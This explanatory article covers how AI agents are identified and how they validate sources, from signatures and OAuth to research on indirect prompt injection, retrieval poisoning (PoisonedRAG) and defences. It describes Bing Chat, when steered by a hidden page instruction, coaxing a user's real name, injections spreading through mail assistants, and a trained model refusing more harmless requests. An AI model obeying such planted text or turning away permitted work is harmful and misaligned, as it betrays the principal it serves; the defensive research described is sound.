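# Distinguishable identities for AI agents and the validation of their sources

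## Agent identity, source validation and the authentication that came before them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as web requests, tool calls or purchases. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task, and it usually runs on the machines of a provider, the company that operates it. Agent identity concerns how other parties establish which agent they are dealing with, who runs it and who it acts for. Source validation concerns how an agent checks where information came from, whether anyone altered it, and whether to believe it or act on it.

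Buying a train ticket through an AI agent raises the problems of both agent identity and source validation. Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy her a ticket for at most 80 euros before 18:00. The agent opens the rail company's website, finds a fare and tries to pay. The rail site is the relying party, the one that must decide whether to accept a claimed identity, and its operators need to know whose agent this is. The agent has to establish whether the fare page really comes from the rail company and whether the fare is correct.

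Most of the technology for identifying agents and validating their sources is older than agents. Engineers built it for people using browsers, for servers and for search-engine crawlers, and much of the difficulty with agents arises where they differ from all three.

### Names, checks and permissions

An identifier is a label that refers to one agent, provider or principal. The label does not prove who is using it, since any program can call itself "Ana's travel agent". Identification is claiming an identifier, authentication is checking that the party is the one the identifier names, and authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. For example, the rail site can authenticate Ana's agent and still refuse to let it cancel her season ticket.

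Attestation is signed evidence about which software is running, and where. It matters for agents because one configuration can run as many copies at once (agent instances), each with its own task, memory and credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how this works in SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to running software. An issuing service verifies properties of the process that requests a credential before giving it a short-lived one. The credential shows that the process is trusted, but does not guarantee what it will do next. This is a serious limitation with language models, since the same model can give different outputs on the same input.

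According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards institute, points out that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or service that obtains it can use it. Giving the agent Ana's password is no better, because the rail company's log would then show Ana herself buying the ticket. If the agent bought the wrong one, nobody could tell from the log whether she or the agent had made the mistake.

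### How a signature works

The provider of Ana's agent generates a key pair, which consists of two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone can use the public key to check what the private key produced, but working out the private key from the public one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Suppose the provider wants to sign the message *m*, "one seat, at most 80 euros". Its software runs *m* through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint *H(m)*, and computes a signature

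*s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*).

It sends *m* and *s* together. The rail site computes the fingerprint afresh from the message that arrived and runs

Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*),

which returns yes or no. If someone on the way changed 80 euros to 180, the fingerprint comes out different and the check fails. It also fails if someone without the private key made up *s*.

An eavesdropper can still record a signed message and send it again later, and the signature will verify. To prevent this replay, the site can issue a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, and accept only a signature over a message containing it. Alternatively, the signer can include a timestamp and the site can reject any message more than, say, a minute old. A copy sent within that minute will still work unless the site also records which messages it has accepted. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*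 (Srinivasan, 2026) describes the nonce method in sign-in by cryptographic wallet, where the website presents a random challenge, the agent signs it and the site verifies the result. The signed web requests of 2025 and 2026 apply the same mathematics to agents' ordinary traffic.

A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, so a thief with a copy of the key can also produce valid signatures. The public key is just a number, and the rail site needs a reason to connect it with the provider's name.

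A certificate states that a given public key belongs to a given name, and a certificate authority signs it. The authority's own key may come with a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root, whose public key the makers of browsers and operating systems have built into their products. Software that receives a certificate follows this chain of trust, checking each signature with the key one level up. It also checks that no certificate in the chain has expired and that the name is the one it meant to reach. Because a certificate is public and anyone can send a copy, the other side must then sign new data to prove that it holds the matching private key. This process shifts trust to the certificate authorities, and an authority that makes a mistake or is controlled by an intruder can certify a key under the wrong name.

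### Permission without a password

Authenticating a party does not determine what it is allowed to do. OAuth 2.0 is the usual web standard for delegation, in which a principal grants limited authority to a program.

Suppose the agent needs Ana's rail account because her discount card is registered there. It sends her browser to the rail company's own login page. Ana logs in, reads what the agent is requesting and agrees. The company's authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for a permission such as "may view and buy tickets in this account for the next hour". The agent attaches the token to its requests. For each request, the site checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, is meant for this service and covers the requested action. The agent never sees Ana's password, and she can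 cancel the token without changing the password.

An ordinary token is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. NIST names Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession as a remedy, which ties the token to a key pair so that a thief needs the private key as well. Typical permissions are also broad. One might read "buy tickets" without specifying a price such as 80 euros or a time such as 18:00. A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets programs request permissions that specific. OAuth was designed for one step of delegation. Otsuka and colleagues judge that it handles that step well but lacks a way to follow authority down a chain of agents, which is the subject of the 2026 work on token exchange and workload identity.

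### How websites told people from bots

Few websites ever required a signature or a token just to look at a page. They used cheaper signals.

The simplest identifier is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot names itself with every request. It doesn't prove who sent the request, since a program can send any string. Srinivasan reports that Amazon, in its suit against the AI search company Perplexity, complains that Perplexity's Comet presents itself as a standard Chrome browser and not as an AI agent. Such a mismatch can arise by default, because an agent that works by operating a browser will send that browser's string unless its makers change it.

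Robots.txt also relies on the user-agent string. It is a text file in which a site's owner lists, by user-agent name, which paths a bot may fetch and sometimes how long it should wait between requests. Compliance is voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026) calls the file a preference signal that site owners have repurposed as a licensing system. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of web text collected for training that was covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5%, and to over a quarter for text from the most actively maintained domains.

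*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how well individual bots complied with robots.txt. Compliance fell as the instructions grew stricter, from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. Crawlers for search-engine optimisation complied most, with AI assistants and AI search crawlers close behind, which surprised the researchers given what the press had written about AI bots. An earlier study cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found moderate compliance among AI bots and traced some of the violations to spoofing, in which other bots used their names. This limits any such measurement, because the user-agent strings in a server log cannot establish whether a violation came from the named crawler or from another bot using its name.

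Network addresses are harder to fake. Operators of large crawlers publish the ranges of IP addresses they use, so a site can check whether a visitor's address falls within them. The site can also use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, in two steps. It first does a reverse lookup to find the name registered for the visitor's address, and checks that this name ends in the operator's domain. It then looks up that name to confirm that it leads back to the same address. The second step is necessary because whoever controls a block of addresses can enter any name in its reverse record. Together the lookups show that the request came from a machine in the operator's network.

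That works well for a search crawler on fixed machines. But an agent in Ana's browser uses her home IP address, and one on rented cloud servers shares an address range with many unrelated customers. Unwelcome bots spread their requests over proxies, which are other people's machines that pass traffic on. Even a perfect match identifies only the provider, so the rail site still could not confirm that the agent acts for Ana.

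CAPTCHAs test the visitor instead of checking its label. Websites were already using such tests in the late 1990s, and in 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues set out the principle of posing problems that are easy for people and hard for programs. Passing one showed that the visitor could do something software could not, but never which person was present. Software has been catching up for a long time. *Robot Visions* (2026) cites a 2016 attack that solved Google's reCAPTCHA about 71% of the time, and a later agent that solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types at 2.4 US cents each. In its own test, free vision models on a local machine passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions.

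Other tests are less flattering to the machines. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, set eight AI agents ten families of interactive puzzles. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages and 79.2% when the researchers surrounded the puzzle with distracting content. Then they began checking the manner of solving too, accepting a right answer only if the record of clicks and drags fitted a proper solving process. On the eight families with such a check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the highest score, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 45%. (These were the benchmark's own rules. Commercial bot detection may be stricter or laxer.)

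The gap between people and models on CAPTCHAs looks more like a lack of practice than a fixed limit. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same 4,000 puzzles. People solved 94.1%, and three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model started at 11.4%, largely because it seldom reached the step of pressing the submit button, and rose to 71.7% after training on puzzles of the same types. An earlier stage of that model solved 86% when given five tries. Some CAPTCHAs remain difficult for models. *DarKnight* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 5 solved under 50% of those guarding dark-web sites. CAPTCHAs therefore still hinder bots, and rare, well-defended ones can hinder them considerably, but passing a common one is now poor evidence that a user is human.

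It also tests for the wrong thing, because the rail company may be glad to serve Ana's agent even though it is a bot. A test that separates people from software either turns away a paying customer or, if the agent gets through, leads the company to believe wrongly that Ana is at the keyboard.

### Authentic, unaltered, true

The agent also relies on an older tool when it connects to the rail site. TLS, the protocol behind "https", uses a certificate to authenticate the site's domain name, then encrypts the traffic and detects any change to it on the way. TLS protects only the connection, so the agent's saved copy of the fare page carries no signature that anyone else could check.

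In signed email and signed code, the signature travels with the object. A mail server can sign outgoing messages using a standard called DKIM, which publishes the public key in the domain's DNS records, or the writer can sign personally with a system such as PGP. Software publishers sign their programs, and an operating system can verify the signature before running one. A DKIM signature shows that the domain's server signed the message, but an intruder could have written it from a hijacked mailbox. A signature on a program shows who published it and that nobody has modified it since, but a publisher can also sign harmful code.

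Content has an authentic origin if it comes from the party it names, is unaltered if it arrives as it was sent, and is true if what it states is correct. Signatures and TLS help check origin and alteration, but not truth. Content often has some of these properties without the others. If the rail company forgot to update a price this morning, its server delivers a fare that is authentic and unaltered but false. A timetable that a traveller retyped on a forum has no verifiable origin but may be right to the minute. A fraudster can register a domain one letter away from the rail company's and get a valid certificate for it. The agent's TLS check will then succeed, because the agent is connected to the misspelled domain that the certificate names.

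Sources are harder to validate on pages with many authors. On the rail company's page, a visitor has commented below the fare that the line is closed from 16:00. The agent receives the fare and the comment through the same TLS connection, under the same certificate, although the rail company wrote only the fare.

A signature does show who made a false statement. If the rail company signs its fares, Ana can later show what it promised. But the agent has to buy the ticket before 18:00, and for that it needs another reason to believe what it reads. The obvious way to get one is to check other sources.

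### One owner, many names

Suppose the agent checks five travel sites, all five report the line closed, and it books a bus. If a bus company owns all five sites, the agent has relied on a single source. Each site can still have its own domain and valid certificate, because a certificate authority confirms control of a domain name but does not check how many other names the same owner controls.

In 2002 John Douceur of Microsoft Research gave this problem its name and basic theory in *The Sybil Attack*. In a Sybil attack, one party forges multiple identities. Douceur studied peer-to-peer networks, which guard against hostile machines by giving the same job to several machines. His model favors the defender by assuming that messages always arrive and that cryptography works. An identity can be the hash of a public key, which nobody can forge, but this doesn't prevent the attack because one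 machine can generate any number of key pairs.

Without a trusted authority, a machine can only convince others that it is two machines by doing something that one could not, such as solving two hard computational puzzles in the time for one. Douceur proves how little this buys:

- If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant, it can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). The test must be light enough for the weakest to pass.
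- If the checks do not all happen at the same moment, the attacker can pass as any number, reusing the same resources for one identity after another.
- If newcomers get in because *q* accepted members vouch for them, then *q* attackers, or fewer with enough resources to pass as *q*, can vouch for an unlimited number of invented ones.
- If the honest members do not coordinate when they run their checks, even the weakest attacker can collect a separate set of *q* vouchers for each of several identities.

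The result about vouching also applies to PGP's web of trust, where people sign one another's keys. The exceptions would require participants to have nearly equal resources and identities to be checked simultaneously across the whole system, conditions Douceur calls neither justifiable nor practical at scale. Some central authority therefore has to vouch that each identity belongs to a separate entity. Systems that seem to do without such an authority often depend on one implicitly. For example, one storage network derived identities from IP addresses, so it depended on the body that allocates those addresses.

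CAPTCHAs fit this pattern, with human attention as the scarce resource. At 2.4 cents a puzzle and a 60.7% success rate, each pass costs around four cents, so passing as a thousand people costs about forty dollars.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* accepts that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but objects that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each entity gets exactly one certificate. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and costly, and then find and revoke lost and stolen identities.

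### The deputy with two masters

A system can identify every party correctly and still allow a harmful action. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

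The compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its operators, and had no way to specify which it was using for which file, so the attack worked without anyone faking an identity. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two and that permissions also applied to things other than files. Hardy argues instead for capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and because the user has none for the billing file, they could not name it as the output.

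Ana's agent is a deputy of this kind, because it has her authority to pay and reads text written by strangers. If the comment under the fare contains an instruction to buy a gift voucher for someone else, and the agent follows it (an indirect prompt injection), the stranger has spent Ana's money even though every signature and token is valid. The agent is arguably in a worse position than the compiler, which never mistook a file name for a command. A capability that allowed only one payment of up to 80 euros to the rail company would limit the loss, but the agent could still buy a ticket to the wrong town.

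### Data that must not reach the action

What an agent has read is a reason to restrict what it may do. Kenneth Biba developed this idea for military computers in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Security policy at the time dealt with secrecy, or who may read what, while Biba addressed improper changes to data. His example is a database of transport routes that anyone may read but hardly anyone should be able to change, because logistics programs depend on it in an emergency.

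He gives every active program *s* and every piece of data *o* an integrity level *i*. In the strict version of his policy,

- *s* may read *o* only if *i(s)* ≤ *i(o)*;
- *s* may change *o* only if *i(o)* ≤ *i(s)*;
- a program may call another only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

If information passes from data *o₁* through a program *s₁* into data *o₂*, the reading rule gives *i(s₁)* ≤ *i(o₁)* and the changing rule gives *i(o₂)* ≤ *i(s₁)*, so *i(o₂)* ≤ *i(o₁)*. The same holds at every further step, so low-integrity data never ends up in anything of higher integrity.

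This rule prevents a trusted program from reading most outside content. An agent with the right to pay could not open a page with a stranger's comment on it. Biba also describes a "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything but drops to the lowest level it has read. Ana's agent could then read the comment but would lose the right to pay. MITRE's report acknowledges that this policy causes disagreeable behaviour, since a program can cut itself off from its own work and recover only by restarting. A third policy, the ring policy, lets programs read everything and keep their level, but each program must validate what it reads. An agent that browses freely while holding a payment token is in the same position as a program under the ring policy, and it relies on a language model to do the validation.

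Biba defines integrity as keeping to a standard, without claiming that the standard is good, so integrity in this sense does not guarantee truth either. The integrity levels come from outside the system, and the theorem holds only to the extent that somebody assigned them properly. Assigning them properly is most of the difficulty in Ana's errand, because the price has to count as good enough to act on, or she gets no ticket, while the comment two lines below it must not count at all.

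## 2023 to 2024: experiments on agents that obey or believe what they read

Biba's rules work only if a system keeps data from different sources apart. But the language model that chooses the next step in most agents receives its input as one sequence. Before each step, the agent's software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system message), Ana's request, the model's earlier outputs and whatever the tools have returned, including the fare page with the stranger's comment, into one text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts which tokens come next. Special tokens mark where each message starts, but they are part of the same sequence. Nothing in the model's design prevents a sentence on the fare page from influencing the output just as a sentence from Ana would.

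Developers also train models to follow instructions, but the wording of an instruction doesn't show who gave it. A request to transfer fifty dollars is legitimate when the account's owner types it and an attack when it arrives in a stranger's email. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) compare the situation to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. People who imitated the tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but the researchers saw no straightforward way to do that with the language models of the time.

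### Commands hidden in a page

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the application will read it instead of taking part in the conversation.

The researchers tried the attack on three kinds of system. The first was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put their instructions in parts of a page that browsers do not display. The second was a chat application they built on OpenAI's models, with mock tools for search, email, an address book and a memory. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

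One page instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat made small talk about the user's work, asked whether he wrote under a pen name, and then offered him a supposedly personal link that would have sent his name to the attacker. Other injected instructions made it announce that the user had won a gift card or deny that Albert Einstein had received a Nobel Prize. When a page told it to avoid *The New York Times*, it also searched for material against the newspaper. Bing Chat had a filter that ended the conversation if a user typed a known attack, but the same text got through when it came from a page.

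In the mock email application, the model forwarded the malicious message to people in the user's address book, so that the instruction could spread from one assistant to the next. Another injection made the model save part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation, which restarted the attack. Copilot was harder to steer, since injections worked in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

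Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack was possible and needed little skill. They worked with local files and mock tools, partly to avoid planting attacks on the public web, and they mention that many of their injections worked at the first attempt. They did not measure success rates, so further experiments were needed to find out how often the attack would succeed and against which defences.

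### Marking untrusted text

The first defences left the single stream as it was and tried to make the model respect the origin of each part. Spotlighting, the method of Hines and colleagues, changes the untrusted text before the model sees it and explains the change in the system message. They tested three versions:

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that every part of the document carries the mark.
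- Encoding rewrites the whole document in a scheme such as base64, which represents any data with a limited set of characters.

The test used 1,000 generated documents, each with an injected instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to summarise the documents, it followed the injected instruction in between 50% and 60% of them. A plain warning in the system message made almost no difference. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was answering questions about the documents, the rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

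GPT-3.5 Turbo read encoded text poorly, and its scores on ordinary language tasks dropped sharply. Some of the attacks counted in the figure for encoding may therefore have failed because the model could not understand them. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4, which handled it well.

An attacker who knows the closing symbol can also write it into the document and continue as though the untrusted part had ended, so the researchers advise against delimiting in practice. For datamarking, they suggest a fresh random mark each time. If the mark has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, a single guess succeeds with probability 1/*Nᵏ*, or about one in 24 million for five characters out of thirty. But guessing the mark is only one way to attack, and the keyword test did not include attackers who tailored their text to the defence.

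Hines and colleagues thought spotlighting helped because the marks show the model where text comes from, but they admitted that they did not clearly understand why it worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a less reassuring explanation. Google's researchers inserted marks into emails every eight characters and found that the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the malicious phrases. If that is right, the marks were garbling the command more than they were identifying its source, and an attack phrased to survive the garbling should get through.

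### Training on an order of authority

A provider can also train the model itself to rank its sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ranked system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool results. The model should follow a lower-level instruction only if it fits with the higher-level ones.

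They generated training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting ones, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-level instruction. For these conflicting examples, another model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote injections into search results.

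Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had kept out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well. But the trained model refused harmless requests more often in two sets of prompts written to resemble attacks or to touch on the system message. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

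Websites complicate the ranking because they are full of instructions that a visitor ought to follow. Wallace and colleagues give "click here" for a match score as an example of a compatible instruction, yet in training they treated every instruction found while browsing as conflicting. Ana's agent could not buy a ticket if it treated the rail site's instructions to choose a seat and continue to payment as conflicting. It has to judge which instructions serve her request, and an attacker can write the comment so that it seems to serve that request.

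The hierarchy resembles Biba's integrity levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this comparison, treating the rule that tool outputs must not override a platform's safety rules as a ban on writing upwards. However, Biba's proof assumes a system that blocks every forbidden operation, while a trained model only tends to block them and can fail on an unusual input.

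Training of this kind has since become normal practice, and it has made the labels a target for attackers. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), attackers have forged the markers of a higher-ranking message inside a tool's output, and a model trained to respect rank gives more weight to text with a higher label. The agent's software therefore has to attach the right labels and stop anyone else from attaching them.

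### Scoring usefulness and security separately

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which agents carry out whole errands with simulated tools. Greshake and colleagues had shown single attacks, and the keyword test used documents with no tools or payments involved. The benchmark has four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Within each setting, it pairs every user task with every attacker's goal. The travel agency, for example, has 20 tasks and 7 goals, which makes 140 cases. In one case, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London and the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 cases across the four settings.

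The attacker's text is placed where a stranger could plausibly have written it, such as in an incoming email. After each run, ordinary program code checks the simulated accounts to determine what the agent did. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
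- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite an injection and without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

No single figure would be enough to evaluate an agent. One that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it would also fail to get Ana her ticket.

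In 2024, even the best agents completed less than 66% of the tasks when they were not under attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate program screened for injections. Most models also lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility under attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because weaker models often accepted the injected task but failed to carry it out, so a low attack success rate could reflect a lack of ability.

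These rates come from one generic injection, which told the agent to do the malicious task before its real one. The researchers warned that it is easy to build a defence against a known attack, and designed the benchmark so that others could add new attacks and defences. It was still in use in 2026, when *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counted more than 900 pairings in it and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* used it to compare 13 models from six providers. The 2024 percentages describe models that providers have long since replaced; newer scores come with the defences that researchers began to develop in 2025.

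### False text without any command

An agent that ignored every injected instruction could still believe a page's false report that the line was closed and book Ana a bus. The defences so far do little against this, since a false statement contains no command to ignore.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied this kind of attack on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant texts and gives them to a model along with the question. An encoder *f* turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a question *Q*, the retriever gives every text *T* in the database the score

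*S(Q, T)* = Sim(*f(Q)*, *f(T)*)

Some retrievers use one encoder for questions and another for texts. The retriever passes the *k* texts with the highest scores to the model, which writes an answer from them. The score measures how closely a text matches the question. It does not reflect who wrote the text or whether it is true.

A planted text must therefore score high enough for the retriever to pick it, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. One planted text, aimed at the question of who runs OpenAI, was an invented news item about Tim Cook leaving Apple to take the job. The researchers used GPT-4 to write such passages. In their main setting, the attacker could not see the database or the retriever, or query the model that would answer.

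They chose 100 questions from each of three standard collections and planted five texts per question. The retriever also returned five texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the results were:

| Question collection | Texts in the database | Correct answers without attack | Attacker's answer given | Attacker's answer given after rewording the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 87% |
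| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 79% |

Five planted texts could outweigh millions of others because the model received only the top five search results, nearly all of which were planted. Retrieving more texts diluted the planted ones but didn't stop the attack. On HotpotQA, it still succeeded 41% of the time when 50 texts were retrieved and about a tenth of them were planted. The attack was weaker against an agent that searched in several steps, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections.

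Other defences did little. A filter for unnatural language could not tell the planted texts from genuine ones, since GPT-4 writes fluently. Removing duplicates changed nothing, because each of the five texts was worded differently. Together they formed a small Sybil attack, in which one author appeared as five sources that agreed. The database's owner would also have struggled to notice the attack, since in the main setting the planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions.

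Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The system message told the model to answer from the texts it received, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could get texts into the database. That assumption is reasonable for the open web (they cite an estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents were open to malicious editing) but less so for a company's private archive. However, an attacker may have needed fewer than five texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than existing attacks.

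### What made a page convincing

In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the model mostly saw only the attacker's version. An agent usually finds pages that disagree, and Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) examined how models chose between them in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to collect real web pages on both sides. From each page they took the passage closest to the question.

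A model then received the question with one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had to pick an answer. The researchers repeated this with many pairs, showing each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer the passage supported. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude Instant and LLaMA-2 Chat. The set for LLaMA-2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

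Passages that closely matched the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. Readability and varied vocabulary showed no such correlation. To test for cause and effect, Wan and colleagues also edited the passages and measured the change in how often they won, using the addition of "Thanks for reading!" as a neutral comparison. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the tone more objective, either made no difference or made passages win somewhat less often. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question helped substantially, even when the only change was an opening line that said the text was about that question.

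The quality that got a passage retrieved also helped it persuade the model, and anybody can add that quality to a page. People give more weight to references and a neutral tone, but it is not clear that models should do the same, because a forger can add references too. When the researchers asked models directly how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages persuaded them, so an agent's own account of its trust in a page would have been a poor guide.

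The models had only the text of the passages to go on, because Wan and colleagues told them to use nothing else and did not explicitly include web addresses, publication dates or page headings. Ana's agent would have received a closure notice from the rail company and a rumour from a forum as two anonymous paragraphs. The researchers suggest telling models how trustworthy each source is, or limiting retrieval to trusted sites. Both approaches require somebody to decide which sources deserve trust, a problem that researchers took up in earnest from late 2025.

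## 2024 to early 2025: proposals for agent identifiers

A hijacked agent causes trouble for the websites it visits as well as for its principal. Suppose the comment under the fare makes Ana's agent reserve and abandon hundreds of seats. The rail company can cancel the agent's token or block its IP address, but it cannot tell whether the same agent is doing this to other companies, or whom to ask to shut it down.

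Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and several co-authors proposed agent identifiers for such cases. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats them as one of three ways to learn who uses agents, where, how and for what, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) describes what an identifier might contain and how a site could verify it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) places identifiers among other shared systems that agents would need, such as ways to report incidents and to undo an agent's actions. None of the three papers reports a trial of a working system, and the two from 2024 recommend only further study and limited experiments.

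### What an identifier carries and who reads it

*Visibility into AI Agents* describes an identifier as a mark on an agent's outputs. It may show only that an agent was involved, or it may indicate which one. The mark could be a watermark in an image or an extra line in the header of a web request. Not every output needs an identifier, but Chan and colleagues think purchases might.

*IDs for AI Systems* separates the identifier, a unique string that refers to one instance, from its attributes, the information attached to that string. The rail company learns little from the string alone, so it relies mostly on the attributes. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a provider start with the system card (the developer's document on how the system works and how it did in tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.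 Other attributes could include the provider's name, safety certificates, or the instance's own incident history.

The links between instances matter most when an agent delegates. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents with several providers to make the calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the call record. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The researchers acknowledge that police could also trace IP addresses through internet providers, so the IDs might only save time. They also note that the scammer could pick providers that issue no IDs, unless the telephone company requires them.

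Sites, users and other agents would see an agent's ID when they deal with it, while auditors and regulators might get it later from records. They don't all need to see the same attributes. The rail company might see only that the agent acts for a real person, and a court might get Ana's name. But a company that receives her name can pass it on, and the researchers concede that this is hard to prevent.

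The rail company also has to establish that the ID is genuine. TLS can stop anyone from altering it in transit, and a signature can show who issued it, but neither stops an attacker from attaching a copy of a genuine ID to his own agent. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests binding the ID cryptographically to each output, as C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of media, binds signed claims to a picture. The paper leaves aside whether the issuer deserves trust and whether the attributes are accurate. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so even a verified ID could have linked to an outdated description.

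*Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes three mechanisms. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, as a registry links a number plate to a driver. Certification supports claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes sensitive data. An agent ID identifies a particular instance of the agent and can hold the results of the other two mechanisms.

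Chan and colleagues themselves describe a discouraging precedent for certification. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. In 2009, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Sites with something to hide had more reason to want a certificate. The same could happen with agents if certificates are easy to get.

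### Who would want one

Ana gains little by having her agent present an ID, so most of the pressure to do so would have to come from others. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes that websites limit how many requests an agent can make without an ID, or let agents with IDs skip the CAPTCHA. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs before large transactions. Other people's agents could refuse to deal with an agent that has no ID.

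The model for adopting agent IDs is HTTPS, which became normal without a central authority enforcing it. Browsers warned users about insecure sites, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, issued certificates automatically and for free. The analogy is weaker early on, because an agent ID is useful only where somebody recognises it. A large developer may also prefer an ID that its competitors cannot read. Chan and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that cannot move its profile from Yelp to Google.

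A widely adopted but insecure system would be hard to replace. BGP, the protocol networks use to share routes for traffic, lets any network advertise a route to any other, even one it doesn't have. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally sent out false routing information and took the site down worldwide. A verifiable version has still spread slowly, because a network gains little by switching before the others do.

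### What counts as one agent

An identifier scheme has to define what counts as one agent, which isn't obvious for software. *IDs for AI Systems* defines an instance by its first user and its history of interaction. For example, Ana's conversation with her agent is one instance. If she asks for a different answer halfway through and then continues both versions, they are two instances, because nothing that happens in one affects the other (unless both use something outside the conversation, such as her bank account). If software combines two instances into a new one, the new one gets its own ID, since the originals can continue separately. An instance that Ana saves and reopens keeps its ID.

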